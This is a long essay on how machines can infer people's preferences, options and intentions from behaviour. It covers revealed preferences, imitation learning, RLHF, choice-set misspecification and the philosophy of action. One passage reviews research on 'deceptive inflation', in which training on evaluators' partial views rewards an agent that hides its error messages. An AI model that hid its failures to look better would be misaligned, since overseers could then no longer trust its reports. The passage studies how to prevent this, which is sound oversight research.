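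Beck replies that Thoma's second condition implicitly relies on motives. Meetings belong in the description of the coffee only because the person cares about being calm, so anyone looking for the features that change her choices is looking for what she cares about. Thoma could answer that an observer can find these features by trial, without knowing why they matter. That works if the trials include the right cases. But as Beck points out, if we observe the person only on days without meetings, a function that always ranks coffee above tea will fit every choice we see and still be wrong on the morning of the meeting. Someone who knew that she liked the taste of coffee but that it made her nervous could have predicted that she would choose tea that morning, without ever having seen her drink it.

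A defender of the choice-only view could also try to turn beliefs into choices. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that we can relate beliefs to observable behaviour. As Siniscalchi (2021) explains, one can find out a person's beliefs by offering her side bets on the relevant events. Before Sam eats, we could offer her a choice between £1 if the paste is avocado and £1 if it is wasabi. If she bets on avocado, we know just from watching her choose that she thinks avocado is more likely.

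But the bet reveals her belief only if she wants the pound equally in either case, understands the offer and isn't betting for fun. These are assumptions about what she wants and how well she reasons, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. They are more modest than assumptions about her taste in condiments, and an experimenter can often ensure they hold. But a household robot can't offer her a bet every time she eats.

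Much of the philosophical dispute is about explanation. If Ben's preference for pears is just his habit of choosing them, then saying that he chose pears because he prefers them seems to explain nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain choices by unifying many of them, without identifying their causes. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that mental states are real phenomena that nobody can observe directly, like electrons. A machine that only predicts Ben's next purchase can ignore this question, but one that helps him must account for the choices he makes by mistake.

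### Copying what people do

Imitation learning, whose simplest form is behaviour cloning, seems to need the least theory of mind of any method, since the program only copies what people did.

A program that imitates a person's choices also copies their mistakes, because the record of those choices doesn't show which ones were mistakes. If Ben buys anchovies thinking that they are tuna, a program that orders his groceries by imitation will order anchovies. If he pays too much for his phone contract, a program that handles his bills the same way will renew it.

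Developers can try to remove the mistakes by having the program always take the most common action, instead of copying each action as often as people take it. If 70% of shoppers who want tuna take the right can, a program that copies them faithfully will take the wrong one 30% of the time, while a program that follows the majority will always take the right one. But if a misleading label fools 55% of shoppers, the program that follows the majority will always take the wrong can. Its designers have assumed that people choose correctly more often than they make any particular mistake, which is an assumption about minds even though the program doesn't represent beliefs or desires.

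Copying also assumes that the program responds to the same features of a situation as the person does. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict the recorded braking accurately from the light, but it fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car brakes. Anyone who knew that drivers brake for pedestrians would not have made this mistake.

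Small errors also add up. A program that copies each step correctly 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no person in the record faced, where it has nothing to copy.

### People as programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, try to predict people from much less data by treating them as if they were following scripts. When someone steps onto a pedestrian crossing, a driver only needs to know what people do at crossings, not where that person is going or what she believes. Their method, ROTE, therefore represents a person as a short computer program.

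ROTE shows a language model a record of what someone has done and asks it to write many Python programs that would have produced the same behaviour. It then uses Bayes' rule to decide how much weight each program deserves:

p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) × Π p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

Here λ is a program and h is the record so far of what the person saw (o) and did (a) at each step. The symbol Π means multiplying together the probabilities of all the observed actions. The prior p(λ) is the probability the language model gave to the program's text when writing it. Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and splits the small remainder ε equally among the other actions, in case the person doesn't follow the program exactly.

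Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1, so a predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. One candidate program patrols the walls clockwise and has a prior of 25%, and another fetches the nearest green block and has a prior of 75%. Both predict the first two moves correctly, but only the patrol program predicts the third. The odds for the patrol program are now 0.25 × 0.9 to 0.75 × 0.02, or 15 to 1, so its probability rises to about 94%. ROTE then runs the most probable programs and predicts the action with the largest weighted vote. It can also replace unlikely programs with newly written ones.

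Jha and colleagues tested this in Construction, a small grid world where a figure moves among walls and coloured blocks, and in Partnr, a simulator of household chores. They compared ROTE with behaviour cloning, AutoToM, and simply asking a language model for the next action. AutoToM uses a language model to suggest beliefs and goals and then does inverse planning. The table gives the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly with its best language model, leaving out behaviour cloning, which ROTE also beat.

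| Whose behaviour | ROTE | Asking a language model | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted figures in Construction, several moves ahead | 52 | 34 | 20 |
| People in Construction, several moves ahead | 33 | 18 | 16 |
| Language-model agents in Partnr, one action ahead | 54 | 33 | 5 |

ROTE predicted people's moves roughly as well as other people did. Ten participants played the game, and 25 others watched a recording of someone's first moves and predicted the next five. The human predictors were much better at anticipating purposeful behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE was better on some repetitive routines, such as going up until blocked and then down.

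The results for people are weak evidence about how scripted ordinary life is, because Jha and colleagues asked each player to act out ten scripts they had written for the scripted figures. The result for AutoToM is also weak evidence against inverse planning in general, because AutoToM probably was not working properly. With people, it was right about as often as random guessing among the six actions in Construction would be (17% of the time), and with two of the three language models it scored zero.

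Given twenty steps of a scripted figure's behaviour on one map, ROTE predicted its next ten moves on a different map without revising any of its programs. It was less accurate than on the original map but more accurate than all the other methods. A rule such as "follow the wall anticlockwise" still applies when the walls move, unlike a table of positions and actions.

ROTE has no variables for beliefs or desires, but some of its programs come close to having them. Several of the figures Jha and colleagues wrote search for the shortest path to a block of a certain colour, which amounts to having a goal and a planner. In their illustration from Partnr, a robot picks up a toy, and ROTE is unsure whether it is tidying the bedroom or putting toys on chairs. The candidate scripts also come from a language model trained on human writing, so a good deal of what people know about each other's routines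 reaches ROTE before it has observed anyone. (Whether language models that predict what people do also attribute motives to them is a further question.)

Jha and colleagues found that forcing the programs into a strict script format made predictions much worse in Partnr, where the agents pursue goals without seeing everything. They suggest that inverse planning may suit such cases better. They also note that ROTE predicts only actions. They suggest that, on the philosophical view that a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, predicting a person's internal states and how these change would be equivalent to inferring beliefs.

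Even on that view, we cannot tell from a script whether a choice reflects a want or a lapse. "If it is Saturday, buy a cake" is only Ben's policy written as a program, and it fits equally well whether the cake is a weekly treat or breaks his diet.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses more than the choices themselves, even though evaluators only have to say which of two answers they prefer. Developers fit a reward function that would explain the choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes some methods of this type as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning that uses pairwise comparisons.

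To fit the function, developers usually apply the Boltzmann formula to two options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward that the function gives to an answer, and β is again the evaluator's reliability.

The hidden model of the person is the assumption that β is known and the same for every comparison. Suppose evaluators care three times as much about accuracy as about politeness. They notice politeness easily, so they choose the polite answer 73% of the time when two answers differ only in politeness. Errors are hard to spot, so they choose the accurate answer only 60% of the time when two answers differ only in accuracy. With β fixed at 1, the fitted value is about 1 for politeness and 0.4 for accuracy. If the two values are additive, the fitted function will rank a polite answer with an error above a blunt, accurate one, although the evaluators would prefer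 the accurate one if they noticed the error.

### Evaluators who see only part

The formula also assumes that evaluators know what they are comparing. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI did. They modelled an evaluator as someone who uses what she saw to form a belief about what probably happened, and judges each option by its expected value under that belief. If developers treat her choices as judgements of what really happened, they train the AI to make things look good to her.

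Suppose an AI agent installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log of messages. A working installation is worth 1 to her and a failed one 0. An agent that shows every message succeeds 80% of the time, and when it fails, the log shows errors, so she knows it failed. If the log is clean, she is 95% sure that the installation worked. Her average estimate for this agent is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A second agent suppresses all error messages. It can't use them to repair faults, so it succeeds only 70% of the time, but its log is always clean and her estimate is always 0.95. Training on her comparisons will therefore favour the worse agent, which hides its errors.

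Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent does better by making the evaluator overestimate it. In the opposite case, which they call overjustification, an agent sacrifices real performance to correct an underestimate. Suppose a quiet agent succeeds 90% of the time, but its bare log leaves the evaluator only 60% sure that it succeeded. Another agent prints a long commentary, which slows it down and lowers its success rate to 80%, but the evaluator is 95% sure of its successes and recognises its failures. Her average estimate is 0.76 for this agent and 0.60 for the quiet one, so training will produce long commentaries. Lang and colleagues proved conditions under which training is guaranteed to lead to inflation, overjustification or both. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, since training selects whatever raises the evaluator's estimate.

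They then asked how much developers could learn if they knew what evaluators saw and took it into account. In some cases the comparisons determine the evaluators' values completely, except for a constant added to all of them, but in others no number of comparisons is enough. Suppose a secure installation and an insecure one produce the same log, and evaluators think the two equally likely. Comparing logs cannot distinguish an evaluator who values the secure installation at 1 and the insecure one at 0 from an evaluator who values both at 0.5, because both would value the log at 0.5.

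In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose having the machine model what evaluators believe. In the first example, a learner with an accurate model of how sure a clean log makes the evaluator can infer from her estimate of 0.95 that a working installation has a value of 1. It can then give a hidden failure its true value of 0, so the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. If the model wrongly treated her as only half sure after a clean log, the learner would infer a value of 1.9 for a working installation. The learner also needs information about whether the installation worked, which an outside evaluator may be unable to provide.

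An exact model of people's beliefs is hard to get, so Lang and Forré propose a weaker condition, belief model covering, under which an inexact model is enough. They suggest, as a preliminary proposal, that the internal representations of a large pretrained model could be adapted to model the evaluator's beliefs. If this worked, developers would be interpreting comparisons by attributing beliefs to the people who made them, which the choice-only view was meant to avoid.

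### Where choices are enough

The choice-only view is most convincing where someone wants a prediction and conditions stay much the same. A supermarket deciding how many tins of anchovies to stock does not need to know whether people buy them by mistake, as long as they keep making the same mistakes. A robot in a care home could learn from a script when a resident usually gets up and have the lights on in time. Economists also use fitted functions to make predictions under some new conditions, such as car sales under a different tax, but they have to assume that the tax changes prices and not how people understand or weigh them.

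If the supermarket corrects its labels, it will sell fewer anchovies than you would expect from its past sales, and only someone who knows that shoppers wanted tuna could predict the drop. Gabriel (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people's everyday choices are weak evidence of what they would want in an emergency such as a fire, which is when a machine's guess matters most.

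Gabriel considers revealed preferences as one of several things that an AI system might serve. He grants that a machine could observe the evidence and respond to it in real time, and that economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But he sees no clear reason to give these preferences authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and some want to see others harmed. Long deprivation may also lead people to want less. A machine that learned from the choices of someone who had never been able to afford a dentist might conclude that she does not care about her teeth. Her choices would be consistent and accurately recorded, and the machine could predict them correctly until someone offered her treatment she could afford.

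## What counts as an action, and what the person could have done instead

Nearly all the learners described so far, including those that leave out mental states, began with a list of actions that someone had written. The student looking for lunch moved from square to square on a grid, and the players of Construction had six possible moves. Outside such settings, people fidget, cook, doze off and change their minds. An observer has to decide which parts of this behaviour are actions, which actions they are, and what else the person could have done. Philosophers have disagreed about these questions for decades.

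### Raising an arm

On the usual reading of Wittgenstein's question about the raised arm, an arm's going up is sometimes an action and sometimes not. If someone tickles me in my sleep and my arm goes up, I have not raised it, though a film of my arm might look just the same. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all held that a movement is an action when a desire or an act of will causes it. Davidson's theory, in which the cause is a desire paired with a belief, is a modern version.

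The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to explain why Davidson insisted that reasons explain actions by causing them. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He also likes cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but by assumption only the desire for a haircut explains it. Davidson thought this could only be because that desire caused the trip and the desire for soda did not. Some philosophers reply that it is enough to know what Larry would have done in other circumstances. He went for the haircut if he would still have gone when Gus had no soda, but would not have gone when Gus was not cutting hair. This reply suits a preference learner, which cannot observe causes in Larry's head but may observe what he does on a day when Gus has run out of soda.

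Others reject the subtraction itself because they doubt that anyone can divide an action into a movement and some further ingredient.

### A climber loses his grip

Davidson raised the best-known difficulty for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also come after the movement. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

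One proposed repair is to require that the intention cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. Another is to require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would change what he was doing if he noticed that a latch fastened the rope to his hips. Harry Frankfurt looked at what happens during the movement instead of before it, and held that the agent must be guiding it. For the man with the gun, a promising rule is that the result must come about roughly as he planned.

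None of these has won general agreement. Davidson doubted that anyone could define action in terms of its causes. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) says that the central request for an analysis in his essay on agency "goes unanswered".

Suppose a machine watches the climb and records each moment as either "hold" or "let go". It will treat the slip as a choice. It will correctly infer that the climber wants to be rid of the weight, but it will also infer that he wants this more than he wants the other man to live, and nothing he thought or did supports that. Of all the repairs, the test of sensitivity would help this machine most, because it concerns behaviour. A machine that had watched many people handle ropes might learn that deliberate releases vary with the rope and that slips do not. To learn this, it would need to have seen plenty of both, or be able to change the situation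 and watch what happens.

### One movement under several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the main rival to Davidson's account, describes a man who is moving his arms up and down. When we ask why, he says he is operating a pump. As we keep asking, he says that he is pumping water into a house, that the water is poisoned and he is poisoning the people who live there, and that he thinks their deaths will bring world peace. His answers give the descriptions under which he acts intentionally. If we asked why he was pumping water and he truthfully said he hadn't been aware of doing so, he would not be pumping water intentionally, though he might still be moving his arms intentionally.

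Anscombe and Davidson held that such a man performs one action, which we can describe in several ways. Alvin Goldman held that each description picks out a different action, so the man performs at least four. Davidson's view is attractive because the man need do nothing more to poison the household once he has pumped the water. Its main difficulty is that if A poisons B on Monday and B dies on Thursday, the poisoning seems to be over before the killing is, so it is hard to see how they could be the same event. Davidson proposed one solution in an essay, then replaced it with another in an appendix to a later edition. Jennifer Hornsby takes a position between the two views. On her view, when Mary turns on a light by flipping a switch, she does two things, but her doing one is the same action as her doing the other.

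The number of actions matters less to a preference learner than one might expect, because the options in the Boltzmann formula must exclude each other and Goldman's actions all happen together, so they can't be separate options. But it does matter which description the learner uses when it assigns a value. A machine that describes a man's behaviour as pumping water may conclude that he wants the house to have water and offer to pump for him, whereas it would call the police if it described the same behaviour as poisoning.

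The alternatives also depend on how the action is described. If the man is described as pumping water, he could have carried it in buckets instead. If he is described as poisoning the household, he could have left them alone, and if he is described as bringing peace by killing, he could have written to a newspaper. The learner cannot list what he could have done instead until it has some idea of what he is doing.

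### Where one act ends and the next begins

Davidson's examples are mostly quick actions, like flipping a switch. Cooking an omelette takes longer. The cook decides to make one, checks the ingredients, goes out for milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs. Michael Thompson and several other philosophers hold that the activity itself gives us little basis for separating deciding, preparing and cooking, so any breaks we put between them are largely arbitrary. Their critics think that intending to do something really differs from doing it.

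People can also be in the middle of an action while doing something else. A woman who is writing a letter is still writing it, in a broad sense, when she gets up to make a snack. A learner that records her behaviour minute by minute might infer that she prefers snacks to writing.

The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that people settle many choices long before they act on them. Suppose that in March a woman decides to spend her holiday in Daytona Beach instead of Poughkeepsie, and books a hotel. In July the Poughkeepsie hotels halve their prices, and in August she goes to Daytona Beach. She did not compare the two at the August prices, because she had already decided. Bratman thinks she is right not to reconsider, since people with limited time could not plan anything if they kept reopening their decisions. A learner that assumes she made the choice in August, at the August prices,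 will overestimate how much she prefers Daytona Beach.

Ordinary observers seem to find the breaks between actions without much trouble. In 1973 the psychologist Darren Newtson began showing people films of everyday behaviour and asking them to press a button whenever they judged that one meaningful action had ended and another had begun. In studies of this kind, viewers agree about the breaks far more than chance would predict. They can mark large or small units on request, and the breaks between large units tend to fall where there is also a break between small ones. So observers share a rough way of dividing behaviour, but the right size of unit depends on what the observer wants to know, and the cook might have divided her morning differently.

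### Omissions and habits

Not doing something can reveal as much as doing it. If Ben doesn't ring his mother on her birthday, he may be angry with her, he may have forgotten, or his phone may be dead. Omissions are awkward for Davidson's theory, in which actions are bodily movements, because no particular movement of Ben's is his not ringing. They are also hard for an observer to learn from, because at every moment Ben isn't doing countless things, and few of them reveal what he wants.

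A practical rule is to count an omission as evidence only if the person could have done the thing and had it in mind. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a robot can reach its goal over a paved path or a pristine carpet. The robot can infer that people have taken care not to walk on the carpet and that it should avoid it too. This inference is good if people have crossed the room every day for years, but if someone laid the carpet this morning, its condition is almost no evidence of what people want.

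Habits are harder to classify because a habit can belong to more than one level of action at once. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes levels that run from unconscious or involuntary behaviour, through the goal-directed activity of a spider, to intentional action and the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. Suppose Ben sets off for the dentist on Saturday but, thinking about something else, drives to his office. He steers well and brakes for pedestrians, so he is guiding the car. But if we asked why he was driving to the office, he would say he hadn't realised he was. He is driving intentionally, but he isn't intentionally driving to the office. A learner that records only turns and stops can't represent this difference, and may wrongly conclude that Ben likes going to work on Saturdays.

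Even on a weekday, when he does want to go to the office, his route is weak evidence about how he compares the roads today, because he may have compared them only once, years ago.

### A list written in advance

The designer of a Markov decision process specifies which actions are available in each state before any learning starts. This settles all the questions above, often without anyone noticing that they were open.

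If the listed actions are steps to a neighbouring square, each action lasts one step, and walking round a building counts as twenty actions. The wording of the list also determines how the learner describes the behaviour it evaluates, for instance as moving a lever or as supplying water. If the list has no entry for stumbles and slips, they are either left out of the record or recorded as the nearest listed action, as when a climber's slip is recorded as letting go. The list also determines what the learner assumes the person could have done instead.

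This affects the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. One of the most natural is that people are at least roughly rational, meaning that what they do serves their wants better than most of the alternatives they had. That assumption has no definite content until somebody specifies those alternatives.

### Tea without coffee

A small example shows how much the alternatives can matter. Ben takes tea at a meeting, and a learner has to infer whether he prefers tea or coffee. Beforehand, it assigns equal probability to each. His favourite drink is worth 2 to him, the other drink 1, and no drink 0. He chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

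| | Coffee was available | Coffee was not available |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he takes tea if tea is his favourite | 0.665 | 0.881 |
| Probability that he takes tea if coffee is his favourite | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| Probability, after he takes tea, that tea is his favourite | 73% | 55% |

If there was coffee, Ben's taking tea is fairly good evidence that he prefers it. If there was none, most coffee-lovers would have taken tea too, so the learner can infer little from his choice. If he was also too polite to take nothing, the learner can infer nothing, and the probability that he prefers tea stays at 50%.

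More observations increase the error of a learner with the wrong list of options. If the office never has coffee and Ben takes tea at five meetings in a row, the correct probability that tea is his favourite is about 72%. A learner that assumes coffee was available every time will put it above 99%.

The way the list divides the options has a similar effect. Suppose that coffee was available after all, but tea came in ten varieties, which Ben likes equally well, and the learner lists each as a separate action. The probability that he prefers tea falls from 73% to 55%, almost as if coffee had been unavailable. The formula gives every item on the list its own share of the probability, so a coffee-lover who chooses a little carelessly is quite likely to end up with one of the ten teas. Researchers have adapted the formula to allow for people's indifference between similar options, but the learner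 then needs information about which options Ben considers similar.

### When the learner gets the alternatives wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines errors of this kind. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, which costs more and contains fewer peanuts. She buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

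If a person does something that isn't on the robot's list of her options, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes that can't be detected this way. In their simulations, a person crossed a grid of 400 squares, some of them covered in lava, by the best route open to her. The robot inferred from her route how much she minded lava and how much she minded taking time, then used these estimates to plan its own route. The researchers measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot's route was, by the person's real standards, than the route it would have planned if it had known her real options.

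The results depended on how the robot's list of routes differed from the person's, and on whether she could have taken the best route on either list.

| The robot's list | Could she have taken the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Contains all her routes and some extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
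| Contains all her routes and some extra ones | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so in many cases the mistake did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of almost 25.

The first two rows mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would choose the same route from either list, and each list is equally likely to be hers, the errors cancel out and the expected regret is exactly zero. A wrong list can help, as in the example of Ben's tea. If tea is his favourite, a learner that wrongly assumes there was coffee comes closer to the truth, at 73% instead of 55%, but if coffee is his favourite, the same mistake takes the learner further from the truth.

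The worst errors occur when a person chooses the best of a few poor options, but that choice is the worst on the learner's list of what they could have done. Suppose Ben dislikes walking, and every ten minutes on foot lowers his utility by one unit. Roadworks leave him only a 40-minute route and a 50-minute route to the station, and he takes the shorter. A learner starts by assigning equal probability to Ben liking and disliking walking. If its list contains the two routes he actually had, his choice raises the probability that he dislikes walking to 73%. If its list instead contains routes of 10, 20 and 40 minutes, he appears to have taken the longest, and the probability that he likes walking rises to 96%.

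Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large set of options, which makes this kind of error less likely. This helps only a little in Ben's case, because a learner that adds the 50-minute route to its list will still assign an 88% probability to his enjoying walking. The peanut error also arises because the robot's list is too long, so the advice protects against the worst mistakes more than against ordinary ones. All these results come from simple grids, and the researchers mostly drew the lists at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

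Another experiment gave the simulated person a more human limitation. She assumed that a route had to finish at the goal square, so she never considered one that avoided the lava altogether but ended elsewhere. The robot did consider that route, and it took her failure to use it as evidence that she didn't mind lava much. The robot's regret was 0.666.

### What a choice stands for

In 2020, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* proposed a general method for learning from behaviour that uses a list of the person's options and a grounding, which is a rule that translates each option into something the robot itself could do. The robot's reward function assigns values to robot behaviour, so a person's sentence or push has no value until it is translated.

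| What the person does | What she could have done instead | How the robot interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Left it on | It is better for the robot to stay where it is than to do what it was about to do |
| Tells it to avoid the rug | Given a different instruction | Routes that avoid the rug are better than those that other instructions would have allowed |
| Punishes it | Rewarded it | What she expected it to do is better than what it did |

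The inference from a person's action to her preferences depends on what else she could have done. If she tells a robot "do not go into the water", it could obey by never moving. But she would have told it to stay still if she wanted that, so the robot can infer that she wants it to go somewhere. Similarly, if she switches the robot off when she could have nudged it onto a better course, she probably thinks that a nudge would not be enough.

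Each row of the table also makes the robot assume a particular description of what the person did. If she switches it off because she is going to bed, the robot will conclude that something was wrong with its route. The paper warns that if nobody has shown the person her options, the robot may have the wrong list of them and so infer the wrong rewards. Its interpretations of those options could lead to the same error, since she has not seen those either.

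Grounding becomes harder when people judge behaviour that is still in progress. Suppose an evaluator compares two clips of a kitchen robot. In the first, it has wiped the counter, which is worth 1 to her, and is doing nothing else. In the second, it has made a mess, worth -1 to her, but has almost finished an omelette worth 5. She will prefer the first clip if she counts only what has happened so far, but the second, by 4 to 1, if she includes what she expects to happen next. Another evaluator, who wants the omelette just as much but believes the robot always burns it, may prefer the first. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models evaluators who consider what they expect to happen next. In simulations, this model recovered the same reward function from two people who had the same goals but chose differently because their beliefs differed. A learner that assumed evaluators count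 only what they see would probably have attributed different wants to the two people.

### Asking a language model for the alternatives

Experimenters testing inverse planning have normally avoided the problem of finding the alternative actions by supplying the list themselves. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the list instead. They studied how people interpret what two others do together. For example, a pair at a food truck might bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife and cut it in two, or leave without eating. Their choice is evidence of how much they want the food, how far away the knives are and how close their relationship is.

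The model gives each action a value:

U(a) = w₁ × d × g(a) − w₂ × effort(a) − w₃ × risk(a) × (1 − I)^γ

Here d is how much the pair want the food, and g(a) is how far the action satisfies that desire. Effort is how much physical work the action takes, and risk is how far it exposes the two to each other, for example through saliva. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. The three weights w set how much each part counts. The rest of the model is ordinary inverse planning.

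An example with invented numbers shows why the list matters. Suppose that the burrito is worth 3 to the pair. Biting from the same one lowers that value by 4 for two colleagues, because of the discomfort, but doesn't lower it for a couple. Fetching a knife lowers it by 1 if there is one nearby and by 3 if there isn't, and leaving is worth 0. An observer who thinks the pair equally likely to be colleagues or a couple then sees them share bites. The probability that they are a couple becomes 94% if a knife was nearby, 85% if it was far away, and 78% if the observer never thinks of the knife.

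Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the story, what the pair did and the question for the participants. The model generated other things the pair could have done, usually two to four. In separate prompts, it then rated every action for satisfaction, effort and risk. Because the alternatives varied between runs, the researchers repeated the first step twenty times for each version of each story.

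They tested the model against the judgements of 1,554 American adults in six preregistered experiments. Sixteen stories were about sharing food and sixteen about other kinds of closeness, such as sharing earbuds, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries. Participants rated how much the pair wanted something, how close they were or what the circumstances were, both before and after learning what the pair did. The model predicted the average changes in these ratings with correlations between 0.987 and 0.991. The highest correlation possible, given how much participants agreed with each other, was about 0.997. The researchers fitted the weights without the story being predicted. Weights fitted only to the food stories predicted the changes for the other stories almost as well, with a correlation of 0.977.

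People took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and as weaker evidence of closeness when a knife was hard to get. A version of the model that left out discomfort did not reproduce the effect of the relationship, and a version with only discomfort did not reproduce the effects of desire and effort.

The correlations are good evidence that people take relationships into account in roughly this way, but much weaker evidence that the language model proposes the same alternatives people think of. All the versions used the same proposals, and Chen and colleagues did not compare these proposals with the alternatives people would list, although they cite earlier work that tested such components. They had also written each story around three possible actions, so the alternatives were not hard to guess. After looking at the errors, they changed the model to give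 more weight to alternatives relevant to the question when the action was surprising. They also note that their language model reflects Western norms, and that sharing a dish or revealing one's salary means less in some other cultures.

Chen and colleagues say that the list contains the alternatives an observer might consider, given what the pair did and the question asked, and not everything the pair could have done. That works for predicting how people interpret others, but it can mislead a machine meant to help. A language model asked about the woman with the expensive peanuts would probably say she could have bought the cheaper pack, as most observers would, and so make the same mistake as Freedman and colleagues' robot.

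### A theory or a workable division

A preference learner needs some answer to all these questions, but it does not obviously need a philosophical theory of action. Where the situation limits the options, as with a menu, a road map or a pair of answers on a screen, a simple list of them works well. People also manage without a theory. Different viewers divide films of behaviour at much the same points, and they know that the climber slipped without being able to define the kind of cause an action requires. *On deviant causal chains* has the subtitle "no need for a general criterion", and engineers have even less reason to want one, because they only need to be right about the slips their machine is likely to observe.

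But whether a division works depends on its purpose, and the purpose here is to find out what the person wants. We saw that the learner needs some idea of what the man at the pump wants before it can list his alternatives, but it needs those alternatives to work out what he wants. Davidson came to a related conclusion, that the freedom to act otherwise is a real causal power but nobody can define it without mentioning intention.

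The circularity is not a problem if the learner infers the person's preferences and options together, as inverse planning does with beliefs and desires. Suppose it starts by assuming a 50% chance that the office has coffee. After Ben has taken tea at five meetings, it should be about 76% sure that tea is his favourite and 85% sure that there is no coffee. The 76% is close to the 72% that is right for an office without coffee, and far better than the false certainty of the learner that assumed there was coffee. The learner can also ask about the options. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should check with people when a choice looks odd given the options the robots assumed, and "was there any coffee?" is easier to answer honestly than most questions about motives.

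This method requires a person or program to suggest the possibility that there was no coffee. Language models are a promising source of such possibilities because people have written so much about what they did and might have done. They are less likely to help with options that only this person overlooked. Slips and absent-minded habits are harder still, because a learner that relies on a list of alternatives assumes the person chose one of them. It also has to consider that the person made no choice.

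## Whether intentions can be inferred from behaviour

Even exact knowledge of a person's options and preferences might not be enough to infer what she is trying to do. Ann and Carl both want to swim and buy groceries on Saturday, and neither cares which comes first. Both drive north, towards the pool and the supermarket, but Ann intends to swim first and Carl intends to shop first. The same reward function describes them both and gives the two plans equal value, so even a machine that had learned it perfectly couldn't determine from their driving which of them intends to swim first.

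Bratman treats an intention as a plan that a person commits herself to. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, take five features of intentions from him. Intentions are partial plans whose steps serve an end. They include the expected effects of the person's actions, cover what she will do later, and distinguish what she is committed to bringing about from side effects. They also give her reasons. Once Ann has decided to swim first, for example, she has a reason to pack a towel and leave the ice cream until afterwards.

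### Intended, foreseen and accidental effects

A general orders the bombing of a munitions factory, and civilians who live nearby die. He may have wanted to destroy the factory and accepted that civilians would die. He may have wanted the deaths as a way to break the enemy's morale. Or he may have believed that everyone had left, so the deaths were an accident. His ultimate preferences could be the same in all three cases, since he might regret every death and want only to end the war quickly.

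Suppose a general orders a raid on a factory, knowing it will also kill civilians. His order shows only that he preferred the raid, with all its effects, to his alternatives. A learner might represent his aims by one value for destroying the factory and another for killing the civilians. Values of 3 and −1 explain the order as well as 0 and 2 do, because both pairs add up to 2. The two explanations predict different behaviour if the civilians leave before the raid. A general who wanted to destroy the factory will go ahead with relief, while one who wanted the deaths will look for another target.

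Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that when an act has both good and bad effects, moral judgements can change dramatically depending on which effects the person intended. For example, if you raise your hand and hit someone who has just stood up, people may blame you more for meaning to hit her than for being eager to answer a question.

### The surgeon

In the 1990s neuroscientists discovered brain cells in macaque monkeys that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another individual do so. Some researchers proposed that these "mirror neurons" let an observer understand what others intend by internally rehearsing their movements. Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod argued against this in *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005), using a case based on Robert Louis Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde. Dr Jekyll is a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients.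 As Mr Hyde, he makes exactly the same hand movements on victims who are paralysed but awake. An observer who rehearsed the movements would get the same result both times, although Jekyll intends to heal his patient and Hyde intends to enjoy his victim's pain.

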